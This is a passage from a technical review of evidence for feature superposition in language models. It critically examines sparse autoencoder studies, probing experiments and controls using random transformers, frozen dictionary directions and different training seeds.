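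The damage extended to the model's answers. The model named a country's capital correctly 88% of the time when the country's name was split in two. Removing random MLP outputs lowered this to 74%, and removing those that resembled the country's name lowered it to 41%. MLP layers therefore produce word representations that later computation uses, as the case for neuron superposition assumes. But the experiment removed the output of whole layers, so it can't show how many neurons each word uses or whether words share them. The same results would be possible if every word had its own neuron.

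The most recent of these studies provides evidence about overlap between directions but very little about multi-token words. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, examined 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", in six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. None of the words has more than one token in Pythia, and only eight do in the other model family. For each word, they averaged the residual-stream vectors separately for its noun and verb uses, then split the averages into a part for the word, a part for the grammatical class, and an interaction that neither part explains.

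In the final layer, the word and class parts were almost at right angles to each other, but between 11% and 24% of the interaction's squared length lay in the space they span, compared with at most about 6% for random spaces of the same size. Such overlap doesn't require an additional feature. If the model represented "walk" as more strongly verbal than "run", the difference would appear as an interaction along the class direction, even though grammatical class would be the only feature involved.

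After Houghton and colleagues removed the shared class direction, a probe could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 94% accuracy in the largest Pythia model, where guessing gives 50%. Some of the difference between noun and verb uses must therefore lie along directions that vary from word to word. The study shows that parts of a word's representation overlap, but not that the model has more features than dimensions, because it doesn't count these directions or compare their number with the model's width.

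## Training a sparse dictionary and comparing it with neurons

Probing experiments start from features a researcher has already thought of, and none described so far tested more features than a single layer has neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, from the activations alone, and the researcher then works out what each direction represents. The researcher also chooses the dictionary's length, which makes SAEs the main tool for finding more features than dimensions but also makes their results hard to interpret.

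### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations. The version in Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, works like this:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and save the activation vector x at the chosen site for each token.
2. Encode x as f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + c). Each latent takes a weighted sum of the activations, after subtracting a constant vector b, and adds a constant of its own. The ReLU allows most latents to be completely inactive.
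3. Decode f as x̂ = W_d f + b. Each column of W_d is the direction of one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by the latent's activation and adds up the results.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, averaged over many tokens.

The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active latents. The penalty is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by λ, a number that the researcher sets. The directions have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling the length of every direction and halving every activation.

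The penalty is necessary because a large dictionary can produce the same activations in many ways. For example, three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, sum to zero, so the latent activations (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (6, 5, 5) all produce the same vector. These activations sum to 1, 4 and 16, so minimizing the penalty selects the first, which uses one latent instead of three.

The encoder weights of a latent can differ from its direction. Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar directions had encoder weights that tilted away from each other, which made the latents easier to tell apart. In a replication published with their paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between latents' encoder weights and their directions. Garg and colleagues' readouts for "cat" and "happy" also tilt away from each other.

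### Why the dictionary has to be larger than the layer

If a layer with 512 neurons represents 2,000 features, a list of 512 directions can't include them all. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to summarise activations, finds the direction along which the data vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the previous ones. It can't produce a longer list because a 512-dimensional space has at most 512 directions at right angles to each other.

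PCA can also return components that match none of the features. Suppose five independent, equally common features point to the corners of a pentagon. The activations then have equal variance in every direction in the plane, so the two perpendicular axes PCA returns have an arbitrary orientation, and neither has to match a feature. An SAE with five latents can find all five directions, because using them lets it reconstruct each activation vector with few active latents.

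Bricken and colleagues also tried more powerful methods of dictionary learning but decided against them because they might extract features that the model itself cannot access. Finding the sparsest code exactly is computationally intractable in general, so a language model can't be doing it. An SAE's encoder does about as much computation as one MLP layer, so the model should also be able to access the features the encoder finds.

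The SAE's results depend on the choice of site, dictionary size and sparsity penalty λ. The site can be the MLP neurons, the residual stream, or the output of an attention or MLP layer. The dictionary size is often given as a multiple of the number of dimensions at the site. Raising λ reduces the number of latents active on each token but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure that would identify the best settings but didn't find one, so they relied on several, including how often latents were active and whether they could interpret the latents.

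### A one-layer model with 512 neurons

Towards Monosemanticity studied the simplest language model that has an MLP layer, with a residual stream of 128 dimensions and 512 ReLU neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile. It trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 latents, eight times the number of neurons. Of these, 168 were never active on 100 million tokens, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. Excluding both groups leaves 3,636 latents, about seven per neuron.

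Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated 162 latents and neurons without being told which were which. To avoid judging units only by their strongest examples, he scored 412 activation ranges, spread evenly from zero to the maximum. He gave up to 14 points for his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it matched both the activating text and the tokens the unit made more likely. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median range for latents scored 12.

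The gap is very large, but the evidence comes from a single rater who helped write the paper. The blinding may also have been imperfect, because latents activate much more rarely than neurons and their examples may look different.

Two automated tests used Claude. In the first, which followed Bills and colleagues' method, Claude described each unit and then predicted its activations in 60 new passages of nine tokens. Its predictions were considerably better for latents than for neurons. In the second, Claude used the same description to distinguish tokens that the unit made more likely from random tokens. SAE training doesn't use the output of the model being studied, so an SAE can't do well on this test just by fitting the activations.

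| Measure | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded human rating, median (maximum 14) | 0 | 12 |
| Telling the unit's output tokens from random ones, average (guessing gives 50%) | 58% | 74% |
| Correlation with the most similar unit in a second model, median | 0.46 | 0.72 |

The second model in the last row differed from the first only in its random starting weights, and it had its own SAE. Latents therefore recur across models more reliably than neurons do, which makes it less likely that they are artifacts of one training run.

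Bricken and colleagues report a less favourable result for the latents in an appendix. Half of the passages in their activation test came from text that activates the unit, a far higher share than in ordinary text. When they weighted the passages to correct for this, many latents scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. Probes scored on balanced datasets have the same problem, because false positives that are rare in the test can outnumber the real cases in ordinary text. The uncorrected scores therefore show that Claude could describe the kind of text that activates a latent, but not that it could pick out that text from everything else.

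### Following one latent

The paper's most detailed evidence concerns a few latents for contexts that a computer program can recognise, such as DNA sequences and Arabic script. According to the paper, these latents were chosen because they were easy to check, so they aren't typical.

The latent for Arabic script responds mostly to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. This share rises from 25% of tokens where the latent is barely active to 98% of those where its activation is above 5. The latent misses some Arabic text. It is inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where another latent is active instead. When the tokenizer splits a character into two tokens, the latent is usually active only on the second. Overall, its activation has a correlation of 0.74 with a score for Arabic script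 computed from the characters themselves.

As expected from its meaning, the latent also raises the probability of tokens used in Arabic script. When Bricken and colleagues set it to zero, the model's predictions for Arabic text got worse. They also fixed it at its highest observed value while the model continued a sequence of the numbers 1 to 10, and found that text generated this way matched their interpretations of the latents.

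No single neuron in the layer detects Arabic script as the latent does. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and it had just one. The latent's direction has weights of magnitude at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. The neuron whose activity is most similar to the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, including a little Arabic. Someone who inspected this model one neuron at a time would probably never learn that it detects Arabic script.

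Most latents seem to be spread out in this way. In Nanda's replication on another one-layer model, a single neuron accounted well for the directions of 4% of the latents, and two to ten neurons for another 4%. The other 92% involved many neurons. This is good evidence that features are spread over neurons, but rotation could produce the same result.

Superposition isn't the only reason a neuron can respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain this with an example in which a neuron is either on or off and four equally common features, A to D, are each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly after A and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for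 an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69, even though nothing is in superposition.

No dictionary could separate A from B in this example, because the neuron is in the same state for both. In the real model, the dictionary did separate Arabic from the other languages that activate the same neuron. The other neurons in the layer must therefore carry the information that distinguishes these languages.

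### Dictionaries for the residual stream

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues developed the method in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Bricken and colleagues summarise an interim report from this project, which trained SAEs on the residual stream and one MLP layer of a six-layer model. Under automated scoring in the style of Bills and colleagues, the latents were substantially more interpretable than neurons.

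Cunningham and colleagues concluded that their latents were more interpretable and more monosemantic than units from comparable methods, and that the latents let them identify more precisely which features cause a given behaviour. The method needs no labelled text and far less computation than training the language model. Their results matter for this question because they extend the approach beyond one-layer models and into the residual stream, where bottleneck superposition would occur.

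The 2024 conference version also concludes that it is possible to "resolve superposition in language models". The comparison doesn't establish this, because both of its results could hold in a network that had no more features than dimensions. Beating the residual stream's own coordinates is easy, since almost any rotation mixes them, and beating other methods shows that sparsity is a good guide to interpretable directions.

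### Separating concepts

A more recent comparison has the same weakness, because its baseline is the residual stream and not the MLP neurons. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how differently a unit behaves on text about different concepts, comparing the activations of Gemma-2-2B with those of publicly available SAEs for the same model. The text came from five labelled collections, including news stories in four categories and encyclopaedia entries in 14. The paper uses "neurons" to mean coordinates of the hidden state, and its interventions act on the stream after the last layer.

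For each unit, they estimated the distribution of its activations for each concept and computed the Jensen–Shannon distance between these distributions. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The table gives the average over all units, with the average number of active latents per token in brackets.

| Collection | Concepts | Gemma's own coordinates | 16,000 latents (285 active) | 16,000 latents (116 active) | 65,000 latents (93 active) |
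|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 4 | 0.343 | 0.425 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News categories | 4 | 0.366 | 0.567 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 6 | 0.322 | 0.389 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopaedia entries | 14 | 0.405 | 0.543 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 7 | 0.308 | 0.511 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The SAEs scored higher in every case, including on a second model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. But the score partly rewards sparsity itself. Fereidouni and colleagues assign a distance of 1 to any unit whose activations all fall within one concept, so a latent that is active on a single example gets a perfect score whatever it represents. The model's own coordinates are active on every input and can't benefit from this rule. Of the two SAEs with 16,000 latents, the sparser one scored higher on all five collections.

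The score also measures how well a unit's activations separate concepts, which is not what most researchers mean by monosemanticity. A unit with activations near 10 for sport, 20 for business, 30 for science and 40 for world news would score 1, although it responds to all four. Fereidouni and colleagues defend this by arguing that such a unit still keeps the concepts apart.

Fereidouni and colleagues then tested whether separable units make it easier to remove one concept from the model's predictions without affecting the others. Their method weakens each activation according to how likely it is to come from the target concept. On the encyclopaedia entries, it lowered accuracy on the target concept by 13 percentage points when they applied it to Gemma's own coordinates and by 41 points with the 65,000-latent SAE. Accuracy on the other concepts fell by about one point in both cases. In Gemma,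 this partial suppression was more selective with the SAEs than with the model's own coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they instead switched off a concept's most active units completely, the SAEs did better in only 19 of 40. In the DeepSeek model, the SAE did better in all ten comparisons even when they switched the units off completely.

The weak result for Gemma suggests that many of the most active latents in its SAEs serve several concepts. An overlap count supports this. For each part of speech, Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. About 38% of the listed coordinates appeared in all four lists, as did about 18% of the listed latents in the smaller SAE. These results are useful for understanding SAEs, but they are little evidence of superposition, because fourteen concepts would fit easily into a residual stream with more than 2,000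 dimensions.

### Neurons as a baseline for circuits

Bricken and colleagues compared latents with neurons in a tiny model with an ungated MLP. Arora and colleagues compared them in Llama 3.1 8B, which has gated MLPs, and used a different criterion, the number of units needed to account for a behaviour. If a model spreads each feature over hundreds of neurons and an SAE gathers it into one latent, explaining a behaviour should take far fewer latents than neurons.

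The behaviour was subject-verb agreement, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank units by their estimated contribution to the model's preference for the correct verb. They kept the highest-ranked units as the circuit, replaced every other unit with its average activation and tested the result on 40 new pairs. Faithfulness is the share of the model's original preference that remains. For example, if the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 when every unit is replaced with its average and 3.6 when only the circuit is kept, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. They also tested whether removing only the circuit destroys the preference.

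Two changes made neurons perform as well as the SAEs, which had eight latents per dimension of the site. The larger change was to use the activations inside the MLP, after the nonlinearity, as the neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which already belong to the residual stream and have no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues found that this change made circuits of the same quality about 100 times smaller.

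The other change was a better way of estimating contributions. The standard method follows the model's gradients along a path between the two sentences, which takes several passes and gives noisy estimates. The new method replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear approximation and needs one pass. With both changes, about 200 neurons (counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence) reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and SAE latents no longer gave a sparser explanation than neurons.

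Arora and colleagues argue that researchers should try neurons before training a dictionary, partly because an SAE's reconstruction error leaves some of the model unexplained. They suspect that gated MLPs let a model represent more features while keeping its neurons sparse, but they didn't test this against a similar model without gates.

The result is evidence against a form of neuron superposition in which the model spreads every feature over a large part of the layer. It is compatible with small groups of shared neurons like the ones Gurnee and colleagues found for "social security". A circuit for verb agreement doesn't show what else its 200 neurons do. The comparison also depends on the quality of the SAEs, because a dictionary that divides one feature among several latents will have larger circuits than necessary.

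Subject-verb agreement may also favour neurons as a test case, because the model needs it in nearly every sentence. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested rare two-word phrases and found that learned directions matched them far better than single neurons did. Features the model needs constantly may come close to having their own neurons, while rare features may share them.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a further limit on neuron circuits, which is that few neurons recur across examples of the same task. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, and extracted a separate circuit of the top 10% of neurons for each of 1,000 examples per task. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits made up a median of only 3.9% or 4.5% of an example's circuit, depending on the ranking method. For whole attention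 heads and MLP layers, the figures were 88.6% and 78.4%.

Removing the few recurring neurons hurt performance on their own task far more than removing another task's neurons did. But most of the neurons that contribute to one addition problem don't recur in most others, so a small average circuit for simple, similar sentences may not be typical. Li and Subramani consider superposition as one of several explanations. Preliminary experiments with learned dictionaries didn't produce more consistent circuits, which suggests that the inconsistency isn't specific to neurons.

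### Why a large dictionary doesn't prove superposition

Bricken and colleagues found 3,636 features in 512 neurons, but that number depends partly on the size of the dictionary, which they set to 4,096 latents before training. They also trained dictionaries of 512 and 131,072 latents on the same neurons of the same language model, so 3,636 should not be read as a count of the model's features.

A large dictionary can also describe activations that contain no features at all. For example, it can reconstruct any list of 512 numbers exactly, even random ones, by using two latents for each number, one that copies it when it is positive and one that copies its absolute value when it is negative. At least half of these 1,024 latents are always inactive. Researchers therefore have to measure how sparse and accurate a dictionary is, and test whether it does better than one trained on activations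 without learned structure. Controls with random networks serve this second purpose.

Accuracy here means how well the language model performs when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. With the dictionary of 4,096 latents, the increase in loss was 21% of the increase from setting the whole MLP layer to zero, which Bricken and colleagues describe as recovering 79% of the layer's contribution. Their largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents and the same sparsity penalty, recovered 94.5%. They consider such percentages overestimates because a model without its MLP is an especially poor baseline, and they reached similarly high percentages by training a model from scratch with a small MLP. The error thus depends on the number of latents, and that number alone doesn't show how many features the layer has.

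The penalty can even make an SAE combine features that don't overlap into additional latents. Suppose a layer represents 100 words and 20 topics with 120 directions, all at right angles, and each token activates one word and one topic with a value of 1. A dictionary of 120 latents rebuilds every activation perfectly, using two active latents that sum to 2. A dictionary of 2,000 latents, one for each combination of word and topic, also rebuilds them perfectly, but it uses a single latent at √2, or about 1.41, so its loss is lower. An SAE with enough latents could therefore learn 2,000 apparent features from a layer of 512 neurons that has no superposition.

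Bricken and colleagues ran into this problem with one of their larger dictionaries, which contained more than a hundred latents that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. They acknowledged that the penalty might have produced these combinations, but suspected that the model represents some of them itself. If "the" and "physics" were separate features, their effects on the next token would add up, while a single feature for "the" in physics text could allow a sharper prediction. This is plausible, but finding that a latent makes physics nouns more likely doesn't confirm it, because the two separate effects added together would do the same.

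Superposition requires that one fixed function can recover more features than there are dimensions. An SAE's encoder meets this requirement trivially if its latents count as the features, because the latents are defined as whatever the encoder computes. A real test requires defining the features independently of the SAE, as Bricken and colleagues did for four of their latents.

The correlations with the independent definitions were 0.80 for DNA, 0.74 for Arabic script, 0.55 for Hebrew script and 0.38 for base64 (a way of writing data as text). Squaring them gives an R² of at most 0.64, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.14 for a linear prediction from the latent. Part of the shortfall comes from the definitions. For example, the base64 definition also covers hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent. However, for the layer to meet the definition of superposition, a single encoder would have to recover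 more than 512 such features.

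## Checking sparse dictionaries against random baselines

A sparse autoencoder produces a long list of latents from almost any activations, including random numbers. To find out how much of its success depends on what a language model has learned, researchers repeat the procedure with part of the learning removed. If a score hardly changes, it is no evidence about the missing part. Each control removes something different:

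| Control | What it removes | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| An untrained transformer, with its weights at their starting values | Everything the model learned | The architecture, the text, and one fixed vector per token |
| Re-randomised weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones | Everything the model learned except the scale of its weights | The same; some versions also keep the trained token vectors |
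| A new random vector at every token | Any link between the text and the activations | The trained layers |
| Frozen dictionary directions | The SAE's learning of its directions | The trained model and the SAE's encoder, which still learns |
| Another training seed | Nothing, but the SAE starts from different random weights | The trained model and the whole of SAE training |

### Interpretable latents in random transformers

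Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the first three controls to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, with 64 latents per dimension and 32 active latents per token. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in a passage activated the latent. The score is the AUC of these judgements.

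In the 6.9B model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. In the 70M model, the randomised versions scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The gap therefore seems to close as models grow. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million didn't change the results for the models tested, and neither did moderate changes to dictionary size and sparsity.

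The size of the dictionaries may explain why the gap closes. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents become more specific as SAEs grow. At 64 latents per dimension, the SAE for the 70M model has 32,768 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary. The SAE for the 6.9B model has 262,144, about five per token, so each token could have its own latent. A latent that responds to only one token is very easy to describe.

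Replacing each token's vector with fresh random numbers lowered the scores to about chance. This shows only that the scoring works, because no description could predict activations that have nothing to do with the text.

Reconstruction accuracy was also broadly similar for trained and randomised models. The exception is the usual test of how well the language model predicts text from the reconstructed activations, which is uninformative for a random model because it already predicts badly. The interpretability score doesn't depend much on the quality of the dictionary either. In the 1B model, SAEs with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time reconstructed the activations much worse, yet their latents were about as interpretable.

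One difference between trained and random models remained. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy of that distribution. A latent that responds only to the token "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. The average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the randomised models it tended to be lower and didn't rise with depth.

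A latent in the twelfth layer of the untrained 6.9B model responded to the word "trainers" regardless of its meaning, in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. A latent in the eighth layer of the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic development bodies.

Latents that responded to many tokens usually had poor descriptions in the random models, but some in the trained model had good ones. Heap and colleagues consider entropy only a rough sign of abstractness. Entropy was also consistently high when each token was given a fresh random vector, and the latents then represent nothing in the text, so high entropy alone is weak evidence of abstractness.

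### Superposed text or a random network

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the high scores in random models. The input text may already be in superposition, and random layers may preserve this. Random layers may also amplify superposition or even create it.

A short calculation supports the idea that random layers can preserve superposition. If an input is a sum of a few feature directions, x = Σ zᵢdᵢ, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = Σ zᵢ(Wdᵢ). The features and their values are the same, and only the directions have changed. (A matrix that maps several directions onto one another can still make the features impossible to read.)

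"Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers" tests whether random layers add sparse structure or preserve structure already in their input. The paper generates data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passes it through a random two-layer MLP, as well as Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. It then measures how sparse an SAE's code can be at a given level of explained variance. Before the MLP, the SAE found much sparser codes for the superposed data than for the noise. After the MLP, the difference was much smaller, so the random network's outputs were fairly sparse whatever the input. Word vectors also had sparser codes after a random MLP. The experiments give some support to both explanations but don't settle which matters more in a random transformer.

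The two explanations have different consequences for using SAEs as evidence. If the text is the source, the SAE has found real features. An untrained Pythia 6.9B stores about 50,000 token vectors in 4,096 dimensions, so a dictionary with one latent per token has recovered more features than the model has dimensions. But the token count already shows this without an SAE or any training. To show that a model has learned to put other features in superposition, one would have to exclude the latents that respond to single tokens.

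If random layers create sparse structure, a sparse autoencoder could find a sparse code for activations even when the input had no sparse features. A good sparse reconstruction would then be evidence of features only if it beat the reconstruction of a random network's activations.

Single-token latents are common, which suggests that the text accounts for much of the effect. The residual stream carries each token's vector through every layer, and random layers only add noise to that vector. The isolated MLP in the toy experiment has no residual stream.

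Real activations differ from Gaussian noise in how quickly reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows. Shi and colleagues describe a control in which Gao and co-workers fitted a law to this decline. Under that law, doubling the number of latents removes about 16% of the reducible error for GPT-2 small and about 3% for Gaussian data with the same number of dimensions. Activations therefore have structure that a larger dictionary can use. A random transformer's activations might have such structure too, so this doesn't show that the model learned it.

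### Explaining the variance without finding the features

An SAE can score well when there is little learned structure to find, as random models show, and it can also score well while missing structure that is there. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the second problem on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 latents and the correct number of active ones, which nobody can do for a real model. They counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

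The test covered four kinds of SAE that differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every data point, recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, fixes only the average number of active latents and found 3 of the 3,200 directions.

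In a more realistic version, some features were present in one data point in 16 and others in fewer than one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. In this distribution, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all activations, so an SAE can explain most of the variance and still miss nearly every rare feature.

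The test is harsh in one respect, because its active features interfere strongly with each other. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, reading a feature along its own direction gives a typical error of about 0.45 for a signal of about 1. If 160 features with random directions were active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the error would be about 0.26. But the features in the test were independent, which should make recovery easier. In a second benchmark with correlated features, all the SAEs explained at least 77% of the variance. The average cosine similarity between a true direction and the closest latent was 0.64 or 0.83 for TopK, depending on its sparsity, and between 0.31 and 0.50 for the others.

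The data was built with 32 features per dimension, so these failures aren't evidence against superposition. They show that a dictionary can be the right size and reconstruct the data fairly well while most of its latents don't correspond to any of the features. The variance an SAE explains in a language model's activations therefore can't show that its latents are features.

### Frozen directions

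Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with SAEs whose training was restricted. One version kept each latent's direction fixed at its random starting value. Another let the directions change but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. A third froze the encoder weights, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the directions.

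They scored probing by how accurately a classifier could detect concepts such as sentiment or language from one or five latents, where guessing gives 0.5. For causal editing, they swapped latents between words. For example, replacing latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" should change the model's answer about the country but not about the language people speak. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with 73,728 latents and an average of 160 active:

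| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions nearly frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Directions frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In the main comparison of automated interpretability, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 and fully trained ones scored 0.90. The score is a language model's accuracy at predicting, from a description of a latent, which passages activate it. Half of the passages do, so chance accuracy is again 0.5. The version with a frozen encoder did much worse, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

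Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. In probing, the SAE with frozen directions scored 0.69 against 0.72 for the trained SAE. In editing, a different baseline, the SAE with nearly frozen directions, scored 0.73 against 0.72. No single restricted version did well on everything. Across both models and all restricted versions, the fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Editing could reveal a difference only at layer 12 of Gemma, because every SAE scored close to 0.5 at the other two sites.

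A "nearly frozen" latent can also learn more than the term suggests. If it starts in a random direction r at right angles to a feature direction w, it can move to 0.8r + 0.6w, which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r and 0.6 with w. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so this is a large move towards the feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a latent has essentially no chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, but it doesn't have to come that close to be useful.

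A stricter limit of 0.95 would still allow a similarity of about 0.31 with w. Under it, explained variance fell to 0.691, but the probing and editing scores were 0.637 and 0.681, not far below those for the looser limit.

The SAE with fully frozen directions is a cleaner control, and its strong probing score is more informative. For any broad concept, some of its 73,728 latents will track it, whatever their directions. Its encoder also still learns when each latent should be active, and the interpretability test depends only on when latents are active. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that people also find patterns in the top examples of random directions. A good description or a good single-latent probe is therefore weak evidence that a latent's direction is a feature direction.

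### Chess

Sparse dictionaries do pass some controls. Shi and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Karvonen and co-workers of transformers trained on transcripts of chess games. Chess has properties that can be checked exactly, such as which piece stands on which square. The study used two measures, coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage measures how well single latents detect these properties. For board reconstruction, the researchers selected latents that indicated a property with a precision of at least 0.95 in one set of games and used them to rebuild the board in other games.

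| | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best dictionaries, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Dictionaries, randomly initialised model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The large gap between 0.85 and 0.01 is for properties that the researchers defined without using the SAE. High scores could still mislead. At the first layer, where probes recovered little information about the board, the reconstruction score was 0.52 because the test included pieces on their starting squares. Leaving those squares out lowered the score to 0.01. Probes on the random model also predicted castling rights with a score of 0.89, because castling rights correlate with the move number and the syntax of the transcript.

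Trained models may be much easier to tell from random ones in chess than in language. A single move in a transcript reveals little about the whole board, so latents that respond to single tokens score badly, whereas in language a latent that responds to one word gets an excellent description. Heap and colleagues add that language has rare features that match meaningful concepts, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. The chess result therefore shows that SAEs can recover learned structure, but not how many latents in a language model's SAE represent it.

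### Editing names in GPT-2

Makelov, Lange and Nanda ran a frozen-direction control on a language task in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024). GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Two such sentences may differ in one name or in the order of the names. The test changes two, four or six latents in the activations for one sentence and checks whether the model then behaves as it would with the activations for the other. It doesn't require interpreting the latents, and it is hard to pass with random directions because changing a few of them can't precisely edit a sum of many.

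SAEs trained on sentences of this kind did much better than SAEs trained on the same sentences with frozen directions, so learned directions matter for this kind of control. However, the SAEs with learned directions edited the order of the names well but the identity of the expected name only slightly.

SAEs trained on general web text did only about as well as the frozen ones. An edit often had to change 32 or more latents to have a clear effect, and some edits replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. Makelov and colleagues didn't tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better ones might pass this control. But most dictionary evidence for superposition comes from SAEs trained on general text, the kind that failed it.

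They also built a dictionary without an SAE, by averaging activations over sentences that share a name or an order. Swapping one of these directions for another had the intended effect on the model's prediction more than 80% of the time. In a footnote, they write that this dictionary exhibits superposition. But only one name can fill each role in a sentence, so these features are as easy to pack into a few dimensions as token vectors are.

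### Other training seeds

If a latent represents a feature, another SAE trained on the same activations with a different random initialization should find it too. Korznikov and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) as evidence that SAEs are very sensitive to initialization. Shi and colleagues collect further studies with more mixed results.

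Leask and co-workers trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents with independent seeds and found that 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never match this closely. Braun and co-workers found that dictionaries trained only to preserve the language model's output learned different latents with each seed, while those trained to reconstruct activations were stable across seeds.

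Agreement between seeds is informative only if the dictionaries differ before training. Brzozowski and Chung examined a type of dictionary known for its stability and found that its runs all started from the same point, so they agreed completely before any training. The stability advantage disappeared when the runs had independent starting points.

Gerasimov et al. (2026) estimated for each latent how likely a similar one is to reappear in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms, but as a group they occupied a small subspace that reappeared across runs. They interpret this as the runs dividing up the same information in different ways, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same positions on a map.

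Unstable latents can inflate feature counts. Suppose 20 of them always fall within the same five-dimensional subspace, but their individual directions depend on the run's random initialization. Only the subspace is reproducible, so counting all 20 as features would suggest four features per dimension without good reason.

A latent that reappears across SAE seeds need not represent anything the language model learned. A latent for the token "tasks", for example, should reappear with every seed, even in SAEs trained on a random transformer. Measuring how much a result depends on the language model's training requires a comparison with a randomised model, because changing the seed only varies the SAE's starting point.

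### Dictionary results that remain evidence

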